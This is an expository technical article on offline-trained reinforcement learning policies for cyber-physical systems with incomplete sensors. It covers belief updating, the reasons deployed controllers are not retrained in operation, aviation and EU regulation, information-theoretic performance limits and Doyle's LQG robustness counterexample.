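# Offline-trained reinforcement learning policies in cyber-physical systems with incomplete sensors

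## What is an offline-trained policy in a physical system, and what does it see?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. Examples include satellites, heated and cooled buildings, walking robots and chemical reactors. Engineers call the physical process the plant. The rule that turns measurements into commands is the policy, or controller. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy by trial and error, or from records of earlier trials. A computer adjusts the parameters of a function, usually the weights of a neural network, until the function's commands score well on some measure of success.

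An offline-trained policy finishes training before it starts controlling the plant. Operators then usually run it as a fixed policy, whose weights do not change in service, for reasons of safety, testing and cost. The policy acts on sensor readings, which rarely include everything that matters.

### The control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the plant, the policy computes a command, actuators carry it out, the plant responds, and the cycle repeats. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that turned InnoCube, a small satellite launched in January 2025, to commanded orientations in orbit. The team trained the network entirely in simulation, on the ground. The satellite has three reaction wheels, motor-driven flywheels that turn it one way when they spin up the other way. Once a second, a gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is rotating, and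 software adds up these rates to estimate how far it has turned. The network receives 39 numbers: the errors in orientation and rotation rate, the speeds of the reaction wheels, the local magnetic field, some quantities computed from these, and the network's own last command. Most of the measurements are included for both the present second and the one before. The network then outputs a torque command for each wheel.

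The satellite's true orientation is not among the 39 numbers. InnoCube has no star tracker, and its magnetometer and sun sensors did not yield an accurate continuous estimate, so the experimenters relied on the gyroscope alone. They assigned a starting orientation before each maneuver and measured everything relative to it. Errors in the measured rates therefore accumulate in the orientation estimate, and nothing else in the loop corrects them. The team points out that this was reasonable for judging how well the network controls the satellite relative to the starting orientation. It would not be adequate for aiming an antenna at a ground station. The 39 numbers also omit the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn about each axis. The designers estimated these from the construction drawings and varied them by up to 15% per axis during training.

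Before any training can start, somebody has to put a number on good control. In reinforcement learning that number is the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which scores taking action $a_t$ when the plant is in state $s_t$. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected discounted sum

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The expectation averages over the random starting state, disturbances and sensor noise, and over any randomness in the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per second, a reward 100 seconds away counts about 37% as much as one received now.

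Control engineers more often minimize a cost $c$, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows is equivalent to maximizing a reward $r = -c$. In a chemical reactor example from *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), the state is a temperature and a concentration, the actions set the coolant flow and the reactant feed, and the cost penalizes energy use and distance from a target. The reward is used in training, and a fixed policy does not receive it while running unless the designers add it as an input.

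### State, observation and belief

The state is everything that determines, apart from chance, what the plant does next. Once the state is known, the past adds nothing to a forecast. The state often includes more than the obvious physical quantities. For example, if a valve responds two seconds after a command, the state also includes commands that have not yet taken effect.

The observation is what the sensors measure of the state. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the observation and the state are the same, which is sometimes true. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice, designers often feed every available measurement into the policy without knowing whether the measurements together make up the full state.

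The standard model of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of

- the possible states, actions and observations;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- an observation model $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability that the sensors then report $o$;
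- the reward and the discount factor.

What the controller has to go on is the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, all observations and actions so far. The history grows without end, which makes it awkward to use directly. The classical remedy is to replace it with the belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each possible state given that history. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, set out the rule for updating a belief over discrete states. With its normalizing denominator written out, it reads

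$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o_{t+1} \mid s'', a_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is a prediction, made by carrying the old belief forward through the transition model. The factor $Z$ corrects this prediction by raising the probability of states that make the new observation likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

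In a POMDP the belief is a sufficient statistic, so a controller with the right belief can act as well as one that stores the entire history. Researchers proved that when the sets of states, actions and observations are finite, one can treat the problem as fully observed, with the belief in place of the state, as *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) recounts.

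### A stuck valve

Take a cooling line whose valve is stuck with a prior probability of 10%. At each reading a flow alarm sounds with probability 80% if the valve is stuck and 10% if it is healthy. The valve's condition does not change between readings, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone and only the correction matters. After one alarm, the probability that the valve is stuck is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%.$$

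Even after the alarm, the valve is slightly more likely to be healthy than stuck, because healthy valves are nine times as common to begin with. A second alarm starts from 47% instead of 10%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.47}{0.8 \times 0.47 + 0.1 \times 0.53} \approx 88\%.$$

If the first reading had been silent and only the second an alarm, the belief that the valve is stuck would be about 16%. The latest reading is an alarm in both cases, but the valve is probably stuck after two alarms and probably healthy after silence followed by an alarm.

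Whether this difference matters depends on the costs. Suppose that shutting the line down costs 6 units, keeping it running with a stuck valve costs 10, and keeping it running with a healthy valve costs nothing. Shutting down is then the better choice only when the belief that the valve is stuck exceeds 60%. A policy that remembers both readings shuts down after two alarms and otherwise keeps the line running, at an expected cost of about 0.8 units. For a policy that acts on the second reading alone, the belief after an alarm is 47%, so its best choice is never to shut down, at an expected cost of 1.0. A controller that could see the valve itself would have an expected cost of 0.6. In this made-up case, remembering both readings closes about half of the gap between acting on the latest reading and knowing the valve's state, with no new sensor.

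The 88% figure assumes that the two alarms are independent given the valve's condition. If a single badly calibrated flow meter produced both, the second alarm would add little evidence, and the belief should stay near 47%. Such a sensor fault is also a hidden part of the state, and a carefully built model would include it.

At 47%, an operator could also do better than either shutting down or continuing to run by commanding the valve to move slightly and watching whether the flow changes. Vernade and colleagues call such moves information-gathering actions, which may be worthwhile because they reduce uncertainty before a high-stakes decision. A policy can use them well only if its choices depend on how uncertain the situation is, which a single best guess of the state leaves out. A well-known exception is a linear plant with Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, where acting on the mean of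 the belief is optimal. The linearity and Gaussian noise also reduce the belief update to the Kalman filter, a short recursive calculation.

Outside such special cases, the exact belief often takes too much computation, and it requires correct models $T$ and $Z$, which the designers may not have. Practical systems keep a summary that is easier to compute, $m_t = u(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$, where $u$ is any rule for updating a memory. Hu and colleagues note that such a summary need not consist of probabilities or contain enough information for the best decision; its usefulness depends on what the rule retains. In reinforcement learning, the usual choices are to stack the last few observations into one input or to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. InnoCube's network uses a stack of two seconds, about the shortest possible. A stack of two readings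 would also be enough for the valve example as described. But if the informative alarm came an hour ago and the memory holds one minute, the policy must again guess from the latest reading.

### Recorded data and simulation

An offline-trained policy finishes training before it controls the real plant. It can learn from records of the plant or from a simulator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed dataset produced by an earlier controller or human operator, called the behavior policy. The learner never tries its own actions during training. In a simulator, the learner tries millions of actions and sees what follows, so the literature classes this training as online reinforcement learning, even though the resulting policy is offline-trained in the sense used here. InnoCube's network was trained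 in a simulator.

Sources of training data differ most in what they reveal about hidden variables. A simulator can expose every variable because it computes the full state at each step, including contact forces and material properties that no sensor on the real machine measures. Researchers call measurements that are available in training but not in operation privileged information. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends using this information to train teacher policies, state estimators and critics (auxiliary networks that predict future reward and are not needed after training), provided that it never leaks into the inputs of the policy that will run. A simulator can also return to a saved state and try a different action, or the same action with a different friction coefficient. For example, one could simulate the same hour with a valve stuck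 and with it healthy, and label every alarm as true or false.

However, all this knowledge is about the model. A simulated valve sticks only if a programmer thought of sticking and guessed how often it happens. Domain randomization, which varies the parameters at random during training, covers wrong guesses about friction or mass, but *World Models* (2026) points out that it leaves the structure of the physics engine unchanged, and that structure may also be wrong. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists sensor signals among the common discrepancies, since a simulator may provide ideal, complete signals where the real readings are partial, noisy or late. Training on such signals does not reward a policy for remembering past readings.

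Records from a real plant reflect every mechanism that was at work while the data accumulated, including those no engineer has thought of, so alarms appear in the log at their true rates. But the log contains only what somebody measured and stored. It may show two alarms and a shutdown but not whether the valve was stuck. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) observes that recording every variable that influenced past decisions can be expensive or even impossible. The people who made those decisions may also have known things that the log omits, a possibility that *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) treats formally. For example, if an operator heard the valve grinding and shut the line down, the log would include the shutdown but not the noise. Such an unrecorded influence on both actions and outcomes is called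 a hidden confounder, and it can mislead a learner about what the actions do. The learner also cannot go back and try actions that the operator did not take.

Privileged information can come from physical sensors as well as simulators. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) mentions costlier sensors that are present during training and absent at deployment. A plant owner could, for example, fit a position sensor to a valve for a month of data collection and then remove it. Full access to the state is often unrealistic, but Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) showed in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic can use any privileged signal that depends on the state, even an incomplete one, without biasing the policy gradient. The finished policy benefits from this information only through its weights. Once the extra sensor is gone, the policy cannot distinguish a stuck valve from a healthy one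 if both have produced the same readings and commands.

### Weights and memory

A fixed policy can still respond differently to the same reading from one day to the next. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $C_t$ is the context, the stored evidence from recent interaction. In operation, $C_t$ changes at every step while $\theta$ stays fixed. If the policy were still learning in the ordinary sense, $\theta$ would change too.

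In the valve example, the weights hold the 10% prior and the two alarm rates, which the policy learned in training and applies to all valves. Memory holds the number of alarms that have sounded for this valve. If the flow meter ages until it gives a false alarm at 40% of readings instead of 10%, the correct belief after two alarms is about 31%, but the fixed calculation still gives 88%, and the policy shuts the line down. The memory still counts alarms correctly, but the policy interprets the count using the old false-alarm rate, so more alarms only raise its estimate.

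If the alarm's reliability varied between training runs, a policy with memory could learn to treat that reliability as another hidden quantity and infer it from the pattern of alarms. This is in-context adaptation, in which a policy changes its behavior based on memory of recent observations while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks this way and do better as relevant evidence accumulates. Run and Ding also require that the stored evidence change later decisions in a way that suits the task. InnoCube's network is a borderline case. Its inputs include the last torque command and the rotation rates before and after it, which in principle provide some information about the satellite's inertia, though only weak evidence over a single second.

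Engineers can also keep only part of a controller fixed. Vernade and colleagues combine a learned policy whose weights stay fixed with a simple low-level controller that retunes its own gains as the plant changes. The network is still a fixed policy, although the controller as a whole adapts.

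## Why are these policies not retrained while they run?

Engineers can handle a deployed policy's weights in three ways. They can let a learning algorithm change them while the policy controls the plant, which the literature calls online or continual learning. They can collect data from the plant, retrain the policy on another computer, test the result and install it. Or they can keep the same weights for the life of the system. People call the policy frozen in both of the last two cases, but replacing it every month lets the controller keep up with slow wear in the plant, while a policy that is never replaced can adjust only through its memory.

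Online learning and policy replacement can use the same equipment. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy*, a guide from the maker of MATLAB, describes a controller board that runs the policy while a separate computer learns from its data and periodically sends back new parameters. This is online learning if the parameters go straight into use, but if engineers test each set first, the plant is run by a series of fixed policies. Several objections to online learning depend on whether engineers run that test.

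### Exploration

Reinforcement learning compares the results of different actions, so the learner has to try some bad ones. In a simulator, this uses only computing time. In the cooling line example, a learner that did not know the cost of running with a stuck valve could find out only by running with one, at a cost of 10 units each time. *COOPO* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining offline and online training, says that physical and safety limits make large-scale exploration infeasible in autonomous driving, additive manufacturing and energy grids.

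A learner can also update from the data that ordinary operation produces, without deliberate experiments. This is safer, but the data contain few examples of actions that the current policy avoids, so the learner's estimates of their value are unreliable.

### Missing rewards and bad readings

A system can learn while it runs only if it can also calculate its reward then. In orbit, InnoCube had only a drifting estimate of its orientation, so a policy learning there would have been rewarded for matching that estimate.

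Ordinary equipment faults cause the same problem. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for hotel cooling whose reward combines comfort and energy use. During its first live trial, the energy meter was awaiting repair, so the system received no energy readings.

A bad sensor reading also does more lasting harm to a policy that is still learning. In a fixed policy, it can spoil the current command, and later ones for as long as it stays in memory. If the policy is trained while it runs, the reading becomes training data and can change the weights used to compute every later command.

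### Computing power

According to MathWorks, a typical controller board lacks the memory and processing power to run a learning algorithm. A desktop computer has enough of both, but its commands may arrive too late or too irregularly unless the plant is slow.

In the hotel system, each building has a fairly powerful computer with 15 GB of memory, on which one pass through the policy network takes 6.3 milliseconds and one learning step takes 266 milliseconds. The valves need a command only every five minutes, which leaves ample time for both. If a walking robot needed a command every 20 milliseconds and ran the same network on the same machine, a single learning step would take more than 13 command intervals, so the learning would have to run as a separate process or on another computer.

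### Forgetting

A neural network that trains on new data can lose skills it learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many situations. Suppose a learning step corrects the policy's output $f_\theta$ in situation $A$, with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$. The output in another situation $B$ then changes by about

$$\Delta f_\theta(x_B) \approx -\eta\, L'\big(f_\theta(x_A)\big)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_A)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_B).$$

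The dot product measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights. Unless it is zero, each correction in $A$ also changes the output in $B$, and if $B$ never occurs in the recent data, no training example corrects that change. A heating and cooling controller that kept training all summer could enter winter with its winter responses altered without anyone having noticed.

Liu and colleagues describe how fine-tuning an offline-trained policy online overwrites what it had learned, because the online data differ from the original dataset. Performance sometimes drops sharply as a result. Mixing old data into each update helps, but the system then has to store those data, and they may describe a plant that has since changed.

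### Tests and certification

Test results apply to the weights that engineers tested. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building a structured argument that a system with a reinforcement learning component is safe. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding. If the vehicle kept learning after its tests, the evidence would describe an earlier policy. In conventional software, engineers can often retest only the parts that a change affects. But a learning step usually changes many of a network's weights slightly, and it is hard to tell which old results still hold.

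The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to rule out learning in operation for now. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine article about the notice, EASA states that continuous or online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments". EASA's proposed approach "at this stage" is for developers to train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled and documented change process, with monitoring in service to detect any drop in performance.

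The notice is not yet law. EASA (2026) still listed it as a proposal in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

Guidance on reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, concentrated on supervised learning and left reinforcement learning for a later issue. Even for supervised learning, EASA would at first exclude components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment. EASA released a draft of Issue 03, which does address reinforcement learning, in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. It was still a draft as of that September paper, so developers had no final EASA guidance even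 for a fixed reinforcement learning policy.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, and whose obligations apply in phases, is more permissive. As adopted, it allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, but Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. Developers of a controller that learns in operation always have a loop to examine, because the controller's commands affect the readings it learns from.

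Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before release and a new one after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider could seek approval for a bounded updating procedure along with the initial weights. In aviation, the Act applies through the sector's own rules, and EASA wrote its stricter proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

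### A hotel controller that learns on site

Ali and colleagues argue that a building controller should keep learning from its own building. They trained a valve policy on a model built from hotel records and kept it frozen while it ran. The live data differed from the training records from the start. The fan was always on in the training records, but it was off in 23% of the live readings from fan-coil units, the small units that cool individual rooms.

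At a second hotel, the team used a statistical model to estimate how much energy the building would use under its ordinary controls. Energy use for comparable weather had risen by 26% in a year. Retraining the model on a longer history cut its error in total energy use over the same test period from 6.05% to 1.38%. This is good evidence that models become less accurate as they age, but this model doesn't control anything and is scheduled to be retrained only once a quarter. The result therefore supports periodic replacement at least as much as continuous learning.

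The part of the system that does learn continuously is a forecaster, a small network that predicts the next temperature of each cooling unit. Every five minutes it makes a prediction, waits for the actual reading, takes one learning step on the error and predicts again. Five sets of checks protect the weights. They

- fill in missing readings from the unit's usual daily pattern;
- clip readings to a plausible range;
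- remove invalid numbers;
- skip learning steps with invalid errors and limit the size of the rest;
- guard against overlapping updates and damaged files.

A false but plausible reading can still get through, though it can move each weight only slightly.

The team replayed eighteen months of records from the first hotel through the live software. The forecaster started from random weights and had no separate retraining, and its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, depending on the type of unit. After three isolated errors of 3 to 5 °C, its predictions settled within one to nine cycles. These results show that continuous learning can stay stable over eighteen months of data. Whether it was necessary is unclear, because the paper gives no figures for a frozen copy of the forecaster or for a guess that the temperature will stay the same. Continuous learning is also less risky in a forecaster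 than in a controller, because a forecaster's errors do not move a valve.

The valve policy learns more slowly. At two each morning, a learner trains for up to 10,000 steps on the day's data and older records, which takes about 45 minutes. An evaluator then scores the new policy on data from Sundays held out of training, and a policy that passes replaces the old one. Operators can restore an earlier version by copying a file. The weights stay fixed between updates. This is offline reinforcement learning repeated every night on a growing dataset, and the hotel's existing control system has so far chosen every command in that dataset.

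Two kinds of safeguard limit the effect of a bad update. Software that learning cannot alter lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, and it takes control from the policy if too many comfort violations occur. A penalty during training also keeps the new policy's commands close to those of the policy in service. A 60-day replay of the learner as first specified showed that the penalty was necessary. That version lacked the penalty and two corrections to its value estimates, and its commands drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the incumbent controller's, where 100 is a fully open valve.

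The valve policy has no comfort or energy results yet. Both the frozen version and the nightly learner have run only in shadow mode, in which the computer logs commands but does not send them to the valves. In its four-week trial, the nightly learner's typical command must stay within 5 percentage points of the frozen policy's. The trial can therefore show that nightly updates do no obvious harm, but it can hardly show that they let the policy adapt to a large change.

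Even with control of the valves, the benefit of one update would be hard to measure. Ali and colleagues calculate that a 10% energy saving would take about four weeks to measure to within half its size, and a 5% saving about four months. With nightly updates, up to 28 versions of the policy would run in four weeks. The trial could show whether the updating procedure saves energy, but not whether a single update improved the policy.

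### Alternating offline and online training

Liu and colleagues address forgetting directly. Their method, COOPO, alternates between training on a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and short periods of online learning. Each offline phase looks for weights that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat A(s,a)/\lambda}\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

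The advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ estimates how much better a recorded action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The first term makes the policy imitate recorded actions, with much more weight on the better ones. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from its previous version, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $\lambda$ sets how conservative the update is. Training then continues online with the standard algorithm PPO before returning to the dataset.

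The team tested COOPO on three simulated walking and running robots, with three datasets for each. It scored highest of twelve methods on seven of the nine tasks and needed about half as many interactions as PPO alone. The listed settings still require 2,500 online episodes (500 cycles of five episodes each). A simulated robot can fall in any number of these without being damaged, but the team did not test the method on hardware.

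Liu and colleagues also argue that limiting each offline update makes the controller change smoothly and safely. If the divergence in a given state is at most $\delta$, the probability of any set of actions there changes by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which is 10 percentage points per update when $\delta = 0.02$. Ten such updates in the same direction could completely replace the policy's behavior, and on some plants a small change in command can cause instability. Liu and colleagues' guarantee also allows performance to drop from one cycle to the next when the advantage estimates are poor.

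The fixed dataset is also a problem on a real plant. The authors acknowledge that it limits adaptation when the task changes over time, because it never takes in new experience. If a pump wears out, each offline phase pulls the policy back toward commands that suited the pump when it was new. The hotel learner adds each day's records to its history, so this should affect it less, although its penalty also slows adaptation.

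Nightly updating is plausible in a hotel because temperatures change slowly, a poor valve command usually causes discomfort rather than damage, and simple fixed limits can contain the effects. But a walking robot can fall within a second of a bad command, and a satellite operator cannot send a technician to fix a failure. For such systems, the evidence so far favors retraining the policy away from the running system and testing each version before it takes control.

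## How much performance and stability do missing measurements cost?

Missing measurements worsen the best performance that any policy can achieve, even when designers know the plant exactly and have unlimited computing power. Retraining can correct a policy that was built for the wrong plant, but it cannot supply the missing measurements. Their absence can also make the best-performing policy unstable when an actuator is only 0.1% stronger than expected.

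### The best score a sensor allows

How much performance is lost when a measurement is missing depends on the task. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) discusses a robot on a short line of cells, one with lava and one with a goal. The robot starts in a random cell outside the lava. The commands left, right, right take it to the goal from any start, so a robot with no sensor can score 3.425 points on average over five steps. The paper's method gives an upper limit of 3.5 points for any policy using a sensor that reports cells at random.

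The method compares every policy with a blind one, which ignores its sensors. Take a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $R_0$ be the best expected reward of a blind choice, and let $I(o;s)$ be the mutual information between observation and state, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. The expected reward $R$ of any policy that does better than the blind choice then satisfies

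$$R\ln\frac{R}{R_0}+(1-R)\ln\frac{1-R}{1-R_0}\;\le\; I(o;s).$$

The left side grows as $R$ rises above $R_0$, so a more informative sensor allows a higher reward. If the sensor is useless, the right side is zero and no policy can do better than choosing without it. For tasks with several steps, the same argument applies backward from the last step.

Engineers can use such limits to compare sensors. In one test, a robot chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles, using a depth sensor that measures distance along a few rays. With five rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, even with a larger network or more training. This limit is estimated from samples and holds with 95% confidence. A neural network trained with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time.

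The limits can also be far too generous, allowing scores that no controller can achieve. In the stuck valve example, a single alarm reading carries about 0.11 units of information. With costs of 0 to 10 rescaled to rewards of 1 to 0, the inequality allows a perfect score. But the reading doesn't improve the score at all, because the best choice is to keep the line running even after an alarm. Majumdar and colleagues also allow other measures of information. One of them, total variation distance, gives a minimum cost of 0.3 for the valve, but even a controller that could see the valve would incur a cost of 0.6.

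### An information budget

Majumdar and colleagues' method requires bounded rewards and a finite set of actions. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) removes both restrictions and gives a lower bound on the expected cost of any policy, however much memory it uses.

Let $P$ be the probability distribution over runs of the real system under an arbitrary policy. The reference process $Q$ has the same plant and policy, but at each step the policy receives a reading drawn at random from those typical of that step, regardless of the plant's state. Under $Q$, the policy can therefore do no better than the best sequence of commands fixed in advance.

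An inequality from statistical physics, the Gibbs variational principle, connects the two processes. For any total cost $J$ and any positive number $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[J]\;\ge\;-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-\beta J}\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The first term on the right is a kind of average cost in the reference process, with extra weight on runs that happened to go well. The second term is a credit for information. Since the plant and the policy are the same in both processes, the divergence equals the mutual information between state and reading, added up over all steps. Let $\bar I$ be an upper limit on this sum, the information budget. Then the lowest achievable cost $J^\star$ satisfies

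$$J^\star\;\ge\;\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\inf_{u}F_\beta(u)-\frac{\bar I}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $F_\beta(u)$ is the weighted average cost under the preset commands $u$. With a budget of zero, the right side equals the cost of the best blind plan.

We still need to calculate the budget. A reading gives more information when the state varies more widely. If a room always stays within 0.1 °C of its target, a thermometer with an error of 1 °C adds almost nothing to what we know about the room's temperature. The state of an uncontrolled plant varies much more, so a budget calculated for such a plant is too large for a well-controlled one, and the resulting bound is too low.

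Pacelli and Theodorou therefore tie the budget to the cost. Suppose that the state is a single number $x$, the cost at each step is $x^2+u^2$, and the sensor noise has variance $\sigma_v^2$. A policy with total cost $J$ over $n$ steps keeps the average of $x^2$ at or below $J/n$, so its budget is at most

$$\bar I(J)=\frac{n}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{J}{n\,\sigma_v^2}\right).$$

A low cost $J$ implies a small budget, which in turn implies a high lower bound $\Phi(J)$ on the cost. If $\Phi(J)$ is greater than $J$, no policy can achieve the cost $J$. Since $\Phi$ falls as $J$ rises, the two are equal at exactly one cost, and no policy can achieve a lower one. Pacelli and Theodorou call this value the self-consistent bound, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

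They tested the bound on two problems. In the first, the state follows $x_{t+1}=0.95x_t+u_t+w_t$ for 100 steps, with disturbances of variance 0.01, and the exact optimum is known. The bound is most accurate when the sensor is too noisy to help much. It reaches half of the optimal cost when the sensor noise has a standard deviation of about 2, and 80% when it is about 10, but $x$ itself has a standard deviation of only about 0.32 without any control. In steady state, the best possible controller has a cost about 15% lower than one without measurements at a noise level of 2, and about 1% lower at 10.

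The second problem is a simulated car that drives a figure eight at constant speed. Its sensor measures position but not heading. When the position noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is the distance the car covers in one step, the self-consistent bound is about 10% of the cost of a conventional controller, so the optimal cost could lie anywhere between the two. The bound based on an uncontrolled car is negative at this noise level, so it gives no information. The figures for the car are slightly less certain than the theorem behind them because the calculation relies on a curvature constant estimated from samples.

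### Doyle's example

A controller should perform well and also stay stable if the plant differs slightly from the model. Engineers measure this tolerance by the gain margin, the range of factors by which the effect of the commands can be multiplied without making the loop unstable.

In the LQG problem, which has a linear plant, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the optimal controller applies a fixed gain to a Kalman filter's estimate of the state. If the controller could see the full state and act continuously, the loop would be guaranteed to stay stable when the optimal gain is multiplied by any number above one half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) proved by counterexample that controllers using a Kalman filter have no guaranteed stability margins.

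Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Doyle's example for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. The plant is

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{bmatrix}1.1052&0.1105\\0&1.1052\end{bmatrix}x_t+\begin{bmatrix}0.0053\\0.1052\end{bmatrix}u_t+\begin{bmatrix}0.1105\\0.1052\end{bmatrix}w_t,\qquad y_t=x_{1,t}+v_t.$$

The sensor measures the first state variable and misses the second. Without control, any deviation eventually grows by more than 10% per step. The disturbance $w_t$ has variance 1,000 and pushes both variables by nearly the same amount, while the sensor noise $v_t$ has variance 1. The cost per step is $1000(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The optimal controller is

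$$\hat x_{t+1}=A\hat x_t+Bu_t+L\,(y_t-\hat x_{1,t}),\qquad u_t=-K\hat x_t,$$

with $K=(9.52,\ 10.26)$ and $L=(1.13,\ 1.00)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the plant's matrices for the state and the command. Its gain margin runs from 0.9802 to 1.0007. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 2% weaker than the model assumes, or 0.07% stronger.

The fragility comes from how the filter estimates the missing measurement. In the model, nearly every unexpected reading comes from the disturbance, which moves both variables together, so the filter corrects its estimate of the unmeasured variable almost as much as its estimate of the measured one. But an actuator that is slightly too strong mainly moves the second variable. The filter treats the resulting error as a disturbance, and the controller multiplies the wrong estimate by about ten to compute its next command.

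If a second sensor measured $x_2$ and the controller applied the same $K$ to the true state, the matrices imply that the loop would stay stable for gains from about 0.19 to 1.35. Measuring the full state does not always help this much in a sampled system. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time example in which even full state feedback loses its upper margin as the penalty on control approaches zero.

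### A learned policy with the same weakness

A reinforcement learner that maximizes the same reward searches for the same controller. Venkataraman and Seiler searched over policies with four adjustable parameters and a memory of two numbers, starting from 30,000 random points and taking 100 gradient steps from each. They calculated every expected reward exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the result. The best policy's expected reward was 8.3% worse than the optimum, and its gain margin ran from 0.9633 to 1.0109, which is wider than the optimal controller's but still tiny. They point out that a policy trained on one robot could destabilize another of the same model because of ordinary manufacturing tolerances.

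In Doyle's example, training with larger disturbances makes the policy less robust, and the margins shrink as the variance of $w_t$ grows. Larger disturbances make it even more reasonable to attribute every unexpected measurement to $w_t$. These disturbances also don't depend on the policy's commands, whereas an error in the actuator's gain has a larger effect when the command is larger, and that effect influences the next command through the sensor. Training with disturbances alone therefore doesn't discourage strong commands that depend on an exact gain.

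Venkataraman and Seiler then varied the gain during training, a narrow form of domain randomization. They multiplied the command by $1+\delta$, with $\delta$ drawn at random between $-b$ and $b$. A policy that works only at the nominal gain fails in some of these training runs, which lowers its average reward. They tried five values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4 and repeated the search 20 times for each. As $b$ increased, the margins widened and performance on the nominal plant fell, so engineers can use $b$ to trade performance for tolerance.

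Changing the reward has a similar effect. Raising the weight on the state in Doyle's example above 1,000 makes the optimal controller suppress disturbances more forcefully, and its margins shrink toward zero. Lowering the weight makes the controller more robust. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that the effect of such weights can be hard to predict in more complex problems, and they consider random gains a more direct remedy.

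Soon after Doyle's paper, *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) described an adjustment procedure that brings a controller with a state estimator as close as desired to the robustness of full state feedback. In its usual form, the engineer designs the estimator as if extra noise entered the plant together with the commands. Such noise resembles an actuator error, unlike the disturbance in Doyle's example, which explains why adding it improves robustness while adding noise like Doyle's reduces it.

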